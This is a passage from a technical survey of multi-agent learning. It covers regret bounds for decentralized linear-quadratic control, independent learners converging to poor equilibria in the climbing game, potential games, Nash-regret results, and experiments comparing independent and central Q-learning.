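The middle sum contains only a small start-up effect and random fluctuations around the long-run cost. Asghari and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this sum is at most of order $\sqrt T\ln(1/\delta)$. In the example above, the private error adds about 1.62 to the cost per step on average, and the total over 10,000 steps typically varies by about 265. The expected value of the middle sum is never positive, because the error starts at zero and its covariance grows toward $\Sigma$.

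The paper omits the cross terms, which are not zero at every step but average to zero because $e_t$ has mean zero and is independent of the auxiliary problem. Their sum fluctuates by at most order $\sqrt T$ as long as the auxiliary problem's total cost grows no faster than $T$, so the regret rate stays the same, with a larger constant.

A single-agent learner supplies the remaining term. One option is Thompson sampling, which draws plausible matrices from the current beliefs and controls the system as if they were correct. In *Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling*, Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain (2017) limit how quickly the time between draws can grow, and draw again when a measure of uncertainty has halved. They prove regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, on average over the prior beliefs. Asghari and colleagues use other single-agent algorithms with the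 same rate, so their two agents' regret has this rate too.

### An experiment without coordination

Asghari and colleagues tested the method with Thompson sampling in 100 simulations of 5,000 steps. They compared agents that used the same random seed with agents that used arbitrary seeds. In both cases, average regret was consistent with growth of order $\sqrt T$.

The simulations don't show that agents can do without a common seed. $Q$ was 0.001 times the identity matrix and $R$ was the identity matrix, so the cost didn't couple the two systems. Agent 2's best action depended only on its own state and the known matrices of system 2, so even a completely wrong estimate of system 1 wouldn't have changed its actions. The simulations therefore test how well agent 1 learns its own system, but not whether the agents coordinate.

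The theory covers larger teams with coupled costs. Regret is of order $\sqrt T$ if every agent with an unknown system sends its state to all others and agents with known systems send nothing. For example, the followers in a convoy may know their own dynamics but not those of the lead vehicle, whose position they can all see. If two agents with unknown systems see both states, they have no private information, and the problem reduces to a single-agent one.

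### Coupled systems and delayed messages

In many networks, one agent's action also affects another agent's state. The team's optimal strategy is then hard to find in general, even when the dynamics are known. It becomes tractable when information is partially nested, meaning that if one agent's action can influence what another later observes, the second agent also knows everything the first knew when it acted. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) states that, for partially nested linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, there is an optimal strategy that is linear in each agent's information.

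Ye, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators with $\sqrt{T}$ Regret*, prove an expected regret of order $\sqrt T$ for such networks, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof assumes that messages, though they can be delayed, travel at least as fast as the effects of actions. It also assumes that the system is stable or that the agents know a controller that stabilizes it.

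The algorithm starts with about $\sqrt T$ steps of random actions. The agents then send their data to a central agent, which estimates the system's matrices and sends the estimates back. After that, the agents act without the central agent. Each agent uses these estimates to work out past disturbances from the states it has received, and its action is a weighted sum of those disturbances.

The agents improve the weights by gradient descent, using only data old enough to have reached everyone who needs it, so they compute the same weights. As in the method with one link, they learn from shared estimates but also act on private information, because each agent applies the weights to more recent disturbances that others may not know yet.

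Random exploration for $N$ steps leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ in the matrices. The regret from this error is proportional to its square, so the total is about

$$N+T\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)^2,$$

which is of order $\sqrt T$ for $N=\sqrt T$. For a million steps, that means 1,000 steps of exploration. An earlier guarantee, in *On the Sample Complexity of Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2021), bounds the loss by the error itself rather than its square. Ye and colleagues calculate that this would give regret of only order $T^{2/3}$ online, even if the system could restart after exploration.

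These learners are not independent throughout, because they use a central agent. In a network where every agent can reach every other, the agents could probably replace the central agent by drawing their exploratory actions from agreed seeds and waiting for all states to arrive. Each could then compute the same estimate of the matrices.

The theorem also requires that the network divide into groups in which every agent can reach every other, with no links between groups, and that the cost couple agents only within a group. A single one-way link doesn't satisfy the network condition, so the theorem doesn't include the earlier result of Asghari and colleagues.

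| Communication pattern | What is unknown | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No links, separate noisy systems that start at zero | Each agent's own system | Order $\sqrt T$ in expectation on a fixed stable system |
| Agent 1 sends its state to agent 2 only | System 1 | Order $\sqrt T$ |
| Agent 1 sends its state to agent 2 only | System 2 | Order $T$ in the worst case |
| Agents with unknown systems send their states to everyone | Any number of systems, if the other agents' systems are known and those agents send nothing | Order $\sqrt T$ |
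| Everyone sees all states | All systems | Order $\sqrt T$ |
| Connected groups, with messages at least as fast as the dynamics | The whole network's dynamics | Order $\sqrt T$ in expectation, with central estimation at the start |

For more general patterns, Ye and colleagues compare their learners with a particular linear control that may not be the best one. A learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ against this benchmark could still have linear regret against the best decentralized control. *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams* (2026) studies a team with this difficulty. The two agents act on the same system, and one agent's action can affect the other's observations after one step, but they share their observations and actions only after at least two.

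Special structure can also reduce the effect of team size. *Thompson sampling for linear quadratic mean-field teams* (Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues, 2020) gives regret of order $M^{1.5}\sqrt T$ for $M$ types of agent, however many agents there are, when agents interact only through the averages of their states and actions. *Scalable regret for learning to control network-coupled subsystems with unknown dynamics* (Sudhakara, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives regret of order $m\sqrt T$ for $m$ subsystems coupled through a network. Treating the network as one large system would give a bound that grows faster than $m$.

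### Partially observed teams

Agents may not see their own states exactly. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) studies problems with finitely many states where agents share information but receive only noisy observations. It bounds the number of samples needed to find a good policy, not the regret during learning.

The bound assumes that observations carry enough information to distinguish between different beliefs about the state. A number $\gamma$ measures how well they do so. If all agents have the same information, the algorithm needs at most

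$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log(SHO/(\gamma\alpha))}\log(1/\delta)$$

samples to reach accuracy $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of actions and observations, and $C$ is a constant. For a fixed problem, this grows like $\alpha^{-k}$, where the exponent $k$ is proportional to $\log(AO)/\gamma^4$. Agents that explored first and then kept the resulting policy would lose at most about order $K^{k/(k+1)}$ over $K$ episodes compared with the value that the algorithm guarantees. For $k=9$, that is $K^{0.9}$.

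For cooperative teams, however, the algorithm guarantees only an approximate equilibrium. Team regret can still be linear at such an equilibrium, as in the first section's example of two radios using their second-best pair of channels.

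## Learners with no agreed protocol: low individual regret and high team regret

Most teams in the earlier sections agreed in advance on an order of joint actions, a timetable or a random seed, or at least on who moves first. Agents from different manufacturers may have no chance to do this. Each then runs its own algorithm on its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of a changing environment. Such learners can often reach an equilibrium, which in a common-reward game is a joint policy that no agent can improve alone. The best equilibrium is the team optimum, but the one they reach may be much worse.

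### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that shows the problem. One agent picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the same reward.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is $(1,1)$. But while the column agent still picks at random, the row agent's average reward is $(11-30+0)/3\approx-6.3$ for row 1, −5.7 for row 2 and 1.7 for row 3. While the row agent picks at random, the column agent's averages for columns 1 to 3 are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore start to favour their third action, and the joint action $(3,3)$ gives them a reward of 5.

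Once the column agent mostly plays column 3, row 2 yields a reward of 6, so the row agent switches to it. Column 2 then yields a reward of 7, so the column agent switches too. In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, two Q-learners made these switches and stayed at $(2,2)$.

At $(2,2)$, the row agent would receive −30 or 0 from its other rows, and the column agent −30 or 6 from its other columns. Each agent is playing its best fixed action given what the other does, so it has no individual regret from then on. The team still loses 4 per round compared with $(1,1)$, or four million over a million rounds. (With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in most earlier sections, the loss is about 0.1 per round.)

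A little exploration doesn't help. If the column agent plays only columns 1 and 2, row 1 is better than row 2 only when the agent plays column 1 more than 47% of the time. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem relative overgeneralisation, in which a worse equilibrium attracts the agents because its actions earn a higher average reward with an arbitrary partner.

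Seeing the partner's actions makes little difference. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which see both actions and keep a separate value for every joint action. Each learner chose its own action by averaging these values over what it expected its partner to do, which gave it nearly the same action values as an independent learner. Claus and Boutilier state that, if exploration fades suitably, the probability of playing an equilibrium approaches 1 for both kinds of learner. Neither kind is sure to reach the best equilibrium. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents whose value estimates used both agents' data ended at $(3,3)$, just as independent agents did, although this isn't an equilibrium because the row agent could get 6 by switching to row 2.

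Joint-action learners can use their extra knowledge if they are optimistic. In a second game by Claus and Boutilier, two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and some mismatches carry a penalty. With a penalty of −10, ordinary learners sometimes settled for 2. Learners that valued each action by the best reward it could lead to also did badly, because they couldn't agree on which of the two good joint actions to play. When they also considered how likely the partner was to match, they reached 10 every time. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) still uses both of Claus and Boutilier's games as tests.

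### Regret against the best reply

Many papers on equilibrium learning report Nash regret, which adds up how much some agent could have gained by changing its policy in each round. If $\pi_t$ is the joint policy in round $t$, then in a common-reward bandit

$$R_{\text{Nash}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\max_b\left[\mu(b,\pi_t^{-i})-\mu(\pi_t)\right].$$

An agent that may choose a new best reply in every round can gain at least as much as one that must keep a single action throughout. And no agent's best reply can earn more than the team optimum. In expectation,

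$$R_i\le R_{\text{Nash}}\le R_{\text{team}}.$$

A bound on team regret therefore also bounds individual and Nash regret, but the climbing game shows that bounding either of those does not bound team regret.

Low individual regret is easy to guarantee in a game with one state. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) explains that standard algorithms such as Hedge keep an agent's regret at order $\sqrt T$ even if the other agents act as adversaries. Hedge raises an action's probability exponentially with its total past reward. If every agent uses such an algorithm, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions in which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which the agents randomize independently and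 no agent can gain by changing its own policy.

### Potential games and independent policy gradient

Independent learners can reach a Nash equilibrium when their interests agree closely enough. In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint action tracks every agent's incentives. If agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $b$ while the others keep their actions, its own reward $u_i$ changes by exactly as much as the potential:

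$$u_i(b,a^{-i})-u_i(a_i,a^{-i})=\Phi(b,a^{-i})-\Phi(a_i,a^{-i}).$$

When agents share a common reward, that reward is a potential function. Agents in a potential game can also have separate rewards, as in a congestion game where drivers choose among roads that slow down as traffic increases.

Because the game has a potential $\Phi$, the agents can move toward an equilibrium without a coordinator. Suppose each agent plays a randomized policy, and let $\ell_i(a,\pi)$ be agent $i$'s average reward from action $a$ when the others follow $\pi$. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that these averages are the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to agent $i$'s action probabilities. Each agent can estimate its part of the gradient from its own rewards alone. If every agent follows its part, the team moves in a direction that increases $\Phi$, even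 though no agent needs to know $\Phi$.

This is the idea behind independent policy gradient. One common version, natural policy gradient, updates the probability of each action by

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a)\propto\pi_i^t(a)\,e^{\eta\,\ell_i(a,\pi^t)},$$

with step size $\eta$. In practice, each agent samples actions from its policy, averages the rewards that follow each action, makes this update, and starts again. When there are states, it uses estimates of the reward still to come.

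Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. In the climbing game, with exact averages, $\eta=0.1$ and uniform starting policies, the agents first move toward a payoff of 5, then 6, and reach 7 at $(2,2)$ within about 200 updates. They stay there because neither agent's gradient points toward another action.

### Current bounds on Nash regret

*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) studies agents that observe noisy costs only for the actions they take. In potential games with one state, its gradient method has Nash regret and individual regret of order $T^{4/5}$. For Markov potential games, which can have many states, the paper lowers the best known Nash regret from $T^{5/6}$ to $T^{4/5}$.

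In *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, Etesami (2026) allows the change in the potential to differ by up to $\alpha$ from the change in an agent's own cost when that agent alone changes its policy. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own costs. If the agents keep their policies fixed while they collect samples, the average gain from a best reply falls like $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, which corresponds to Nash regret of order $T^{3/4}$. If they update after every step along one continuing run, the average gain falls only like $T^{-2/15}$.

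With constants set to 1, agents need $10^8$ steps to bring the first average below 0.01 and $10^{15}$ steps to do the same for the second. The second setting is harder because each update uses a single cost and changes the policy only in the current state, while the other agents change their policies at the same time.

Etesami's bounds also contain terms that don't shrink as $T$ grows. One depends on $\alpha$, another on errors in the estimation method, and a third on how much a single agent's action can change the probabilities of the next state. A team with common rewards has an exact potential, so its $\alpha$ is zero. But if its agents' actions affect the state, the third term remains, so the bound on summed Nash regret is still linear in $T$.

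### Fewer samples for a weaker goal

Agents that settle for an equilibrium do not need to learn about every joint action. Suppose ten agents have four actions each, and one secret joint action gives a reward of 1 while all others give 0.5. Even a coordinator needs on the order of a million tries to find the secret joint action. But the agents are almost certain to start at an equilibrium, because whenever at least two agents deviate from the secret joint action, no single agent can raise the reward by changing its own action.

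*Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026) compares how many samples different methods need to find an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy. The table omits all factors except action counts and powers of $\varepsilon$, so the numbers in the last column, for ten agents with four actions each and $\varepsilon=0.01$, are useful only for comparing the methods.

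| Method | Order of samples | Equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about joint actions | $\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | Nash | 10 billion |
| Independent policy gradient, earlier analyses | $\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^5$ | Nash | 40 billion |
| Best earlier agent-by-agent method for Nash equilibria | $\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^3$ | Nash | 4 million |
| Agent-by-agent learning with a weaker equilibrium | $\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | Coarse correlated | 40,000 |
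| Xiong and Singh | $\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^{11/4}$ | Nash | 1.3 million |

The product $\prod_iA_i$ is the same $A_{\text{joint}}$ as in the regret of agents that replicate a coordinator. In a common-reward game, a learner that has estimated the value of every joint action can pick the best one, so its additional samples give it more than an equilibrium. For small teams, it may even need fewer samples. With two agents and four actions each, its sample count is lower than Xiong and Singh's for every $\varepsilon$ below about 0.16. With ten such agents, it is lower only when $\varepsilon$ is below $6\times10^{-8}$.

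Xiong and Singh mainly aim to reduce communication. Their agents make about $2/\varepsilon$ natural policy gradient updates. Each update requires estimates of the reward every action would earn given the other agents' current policies, and collecting fresh data for these estimates would take a communication round per update. The agents can reuse old data if they weight each sample by how much more likely it is under the current policies than under the old ones, but these weights become unreliable as the policies change.

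The agents therefore extrapolate from the latest gradient to predict their next policies, and collect samples under the predicted policies in advance. One round's data then stays useful for about $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ updates, so the whole run takes order $\varepsilon^{-3/4}$ communication rounds. In each round the agents collect order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples per action and predicted policy, which makes

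$$\varepsilon^{-3/4}\times\varepsilon^{-2}=\varepsilon^{-11/4}$$

samples in total. In an experiment with three agents and ten actions each, ten communication rounds over 5,000 episodes gave results as good as communicating after every episode.

These agents share all their data and current policies in each round, so they aren't independent learners. The theorem also assumes that, throughout the run, every agent keeps a probability of at least $c$ on its currently best actions, and that these actions beat the next best by at least $\Delta$. Nobody can check this in advance. The constants are also large. For three agents with rewards up to 1 and $c=\Delta=0.5$, the theorem guarantees only that no agent can gain more than $2{,}100\,\varepsilon$ at the end.

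Xiong and Singh's results are sample complexities, not regret bounds. They limit how much data the agents need before they can name a good policy, but not how much reward they lose while collecting it. The agents could collect $\varepsilon^{-11/4}$ samples and then keep the resulting policy for the rest of $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants, their Nash regret would be about

$$\varepsilon^{-11/4}+T\varepsilon,$$

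which is of order $T^{11/15}$ for $\varepsilon=T^{-4/15}$. Team regret could still be linear, because the policy they keep may be a poor equilibrium.

### Markov games with conflicting rewards

Once a game has states and the agents' rewards differ, even low individual regret can be out of reach. Foster and colleagues ask for sublinear regret for every agent, measured against all policies, including those that react to what has happened earlier in the episode. They prove three negative results:

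- With two agents that use Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and step, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves this unless PPAD equals P. PPAD is a class of problems whose hardest members include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-agent game, and most theorists believe that no fast algorithm solves them.
- With three agents and arbitrary policies, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves it unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD.
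- With $m$ agents and an unknown game, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $m$, however much computing power it has.

The first two results hold even if the agents know the game in advance. All three also apply to a central algorithm that computes every agent's policy, as long as the agents randomize independently when they act, so decentralization does not cause the difficulty. Foster and colleagues remark that shared randomness would make the problem essentially trivial.

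Their proof turns a one-state game into a Markov game that repeats it many times within an episode. If the agents use only $T$ different joint policies, an agent can learn which one its opponent is following in a number of steps that grows only with $\log T$, then exploit it for the rest of the episode. If no agent can gain in this way, some of the play must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and a fast algorithm for the Markov game would also find that equilibrium.

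Regret depends on which policies the benchmark includes. Suppose one radio picks one of two channels at random before each episode and stays on it for all ten steps. A second radio, which doesn't see the choice, earns 1 for each step it spends on the same channel. A policy that depends only on the step earns 5 on average, but a policy that tries a channel in the first step and switches if it earns nothing averages 9.5. Foster and colleagues note that a 2022 algorithm achieves sublinear regret if the benchmark contains only Markov policies.

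These hardness results concern agents with different rewards. If a fixed number of agents know a common-reward game, they can compute an optimal joint policy by working backwards from the last step, in time polynomial in the size of the game. If they all follow it, no agent can gain by deviating, even with a policy that depends on history. The main difficulty for common-reward learners is reaching a good equilibrium.

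### Reaching the team optimum

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) points out that most research on learning in games with states aims to converge to some equilibrium and largely ignores which one. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) gave the first proof that independent learners can reach the team optimum in such games when state changes and costs are random. Its learners see the common state but not one another's actions.

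The agents divide time into long phases and go through the following steps.

1. During a phase, each agent keeps one deterministic baseline policy, apart from random actions that it takes with a small probability $\rho$. The environment therefore stays the same throughout the phase, and the agent can use ordinary Q-learning on its own actions.
2. At the end of the phase, the agent uses its Q-table to score its baseline policy. It compares this score with its aspiration level, which is the best score from a number of recent phases, with some tolerance.
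3. If the score meets the aspiration level, the agent keeps its policy if it is a best reply, and otherwise switches to a best reply with some probability. With a very small probability $\gamma$, it picks a random policy instead.
4. If the score falls short, the agent picks a random policy with a much larger probability $\kappa$.

The agents don't always switch to a best reply in step 3 because simultaneous changes can cancel out. If they always switched, two radios trying to meet on a channel could keep swapping channels at the same time and never meet.

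The method works because the agents search widely when they are dissatisfied and rarely move when they are satisfied. Yongacoglu and colleagues first analyse an idealized version in which the agents know whether their joint policy is optimal. They leave an optimal joint policy with probability at most $\sum_i\gamma_i$ per phase. If agent $i$ has $N_i$ deterministic policies, they find an optimal one from anywhere else with probability at least $\prod_i\kappa_i/N_i$. In the long run, the share of phases with an optimal joint policy is therefore at least

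$$1-\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i}{\sum_i\gamma_i+\prod_i\kappa_i/N_i}.$$

For the climbing game with $\gamma=0.001$ and $\kappa=1$, this is 98%. But with ten agents and four actions each, $\gamma$ would have to be about $5\times10^{-9}$ to guarantee even 95%. With a single optimum and $\kappa=1$, those agents would need about a million phases on average to find it. States make the search even harder, because a policy needs an action for each state. Two agents with two actions and ten states already have about a million deterministic joint policies. The agents are again searching the full set of joint policies, which they could avoid by accepting any equilibrium.

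The real algorithm replaces knowledge of the optimum with the comparison of scores. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the long-run probability of an optimal baseline policy can be as close to 1 as desired, under these conditions:

- All agents see the full state, and some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other.
- All agents start and end their phases together, and the phases are long enough for accurate Q-tables.
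- The probability $\gamma$ is small enough compared with $\kappa$, and the aspiration level covers enough past phases.
- The tolerances and $\rho$ are below limits that depend on the game.

The second condition requires a small agreed protocol, although the agents need neither a common list of joint actions nor shared randomness.

If the agents know a score that separates optimal policies from all others, they can use it as a fixed aspiration level. With suitably long phases and fading experimentation, their baseline policies then converge to an optimal joint policy with probability 1. In the climbing game, an aspiration level of 9 would be enough.

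Neither result is a regret bound. The agents keep taking random actions, which in the climbing game with $\rho=0.01$ lower the average reward by about 0.35 per round even at the best joint action. Regret therefore grows linearly if $\rho$ is fixed, though far more slowly than at $(2,2)$.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested four versions on a game with two agents, two states and two actions, which has one optimal policy and three worse equilibria. With $\gamma=0.05$, the agents' baseline policies were optimal between 24% and 65% of the time. With $\gamma=0.001$, this rose to between 91% and 98%. Each phase lasted 5,000 to 10,000 steps, which is a lot of data for a game with 16 joint policies.

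Other learning rules also reach the optimum through persistent noise. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time chooses a new action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the reward the action would bring given the other agents' current actions. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this rule to common-reward games with states and proves that the resulting policy approaches the team optimum as the noise $\tau$ goes to zero.

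Less noise raises the long-run share of rounds at $(1,1)$ but makes the search slower. In the climbing game, this share is about 97% for $\tau=1$ and 99.96% for $\tau=0.5$. To reach $(1,1)$ from $(2,2)$, however, the agents have to pass through a joint action with reward 0. This takes on the order of $e^{7/\tau}$ rounds, which is about 1,100 for $\tau=1$ and 1.2 million for $\tau=0.5$.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) also links the agents' exploration rules to the equilibrium they reach, in a class of games that includes those without a potential function. It uses this link to explain how pricing algorithms can come to collude.

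### Independent and central Q-learning in experiments

Independent learners can do well in small problems. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents to reach a common goal on square grids with sides of 8 to 32 cells. On small grids with few agents, all of them often reached the goal, but this success rate fell sharply as the grid became larger or more crowded. Yamaguchi attributes the failures to agents constantly changing one another's environment.

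The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Every condition had at most 1,500 training episodes, although larger grids have far more states to learn. An episode ended once the team's total reward reached 0.8 per agent, so a large, fast team could end it before its last members arrived. The agents also shared one neural network and one store of data, so they weren't fully independent.

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compares independent and central learners directly. Two predators hunt two prey on a grid, and an episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. The paper tests three speed settings (equal speed, faster predators and faster prey), each with limited and unlimited stamina. Each condition has ten runs of 200,000 episodes, on both a 5×5 and an 8×8 grid.

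An independent Q-learner keeps a table for its own five actions and learns from its own reward. A team with central Q-learning keeps one table for its 25 joint actions and learns from the sum of its members' rewards. Each member chooses its action by averaging the table over its partner's possible actions. Predators and prey can each use either method, so the comparison also shows how each method performs in each role against each type of opponent.

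Central Q-learning did worse in both roles. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture prey, and its prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. Its predators also coordinated no better. Learning from the summed reward explains part of the difference, because the sum obscures how much each agent's own action contributed. When both teams used the same method at equal speed on the small grid, the summed reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps and the joint table added another 4.3.

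The first section's argument that a coordinator is never worse applies only to the best possible coordinator. This central learner also loses much of its advantage by averaging. In the climbing game, an agent that knew the whole reward table and averaged over its partner's actions would still value its first action at −6.3, and both agents would choose their third action. A coordinator that picked the largest entry in the table would choose $(1,1)$.

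Atif and colleagues therefore also tested predators that take the best joint action in the shared table. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this shortened the hunt from 40.8 to 23.7 steps (42%). In the other settings on that grid it helped little or not at all, and on the larger grid it lengthened the hunt in every setting.

| | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | About 280,000 | 11.3 million |
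| Share of states visited | 92–99% | 40–58% |
| Comparisons in which central Q-learning did significantly worse | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Effect of choosing the best joint action | Up to 42% faster | 6–15% slower |
| Visits in which the team had never tried the joint action it rated best | 14–27% | 80–94% |

The last row suggests why the benefit disappeared. All table entries start at zero and most rewards are negative, so untried joint actions tend to have the highest estimated values. On the large grid, choosing the joint action with the highest estimate mostly meant trying a new one. In these experiments, centralization helped only when the team acted on joint values and had tried enough joint actions to learn those values. Atif and colleagues find this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

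Poor coverage also made the comparison depend on how the learners broke ties, because many greedy choices were between untried actions with equal values. When both teams used the same method on the larger grid, independent learners that always took the first of several tied actions, a programming default, caught prey sooner than central learners in five of six settings. When the independent learners broke ties at random, as the central learners did, the central learners were faster in five of the six.

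The experiment doesn't measure regret, and it gives the predators little reason to coordinate because one predator can catch prey alone. Atif and colleagues have programmed a version in which two predators are needed for a capture, as in the team problems where coordination matters most, but they have not yet run it.
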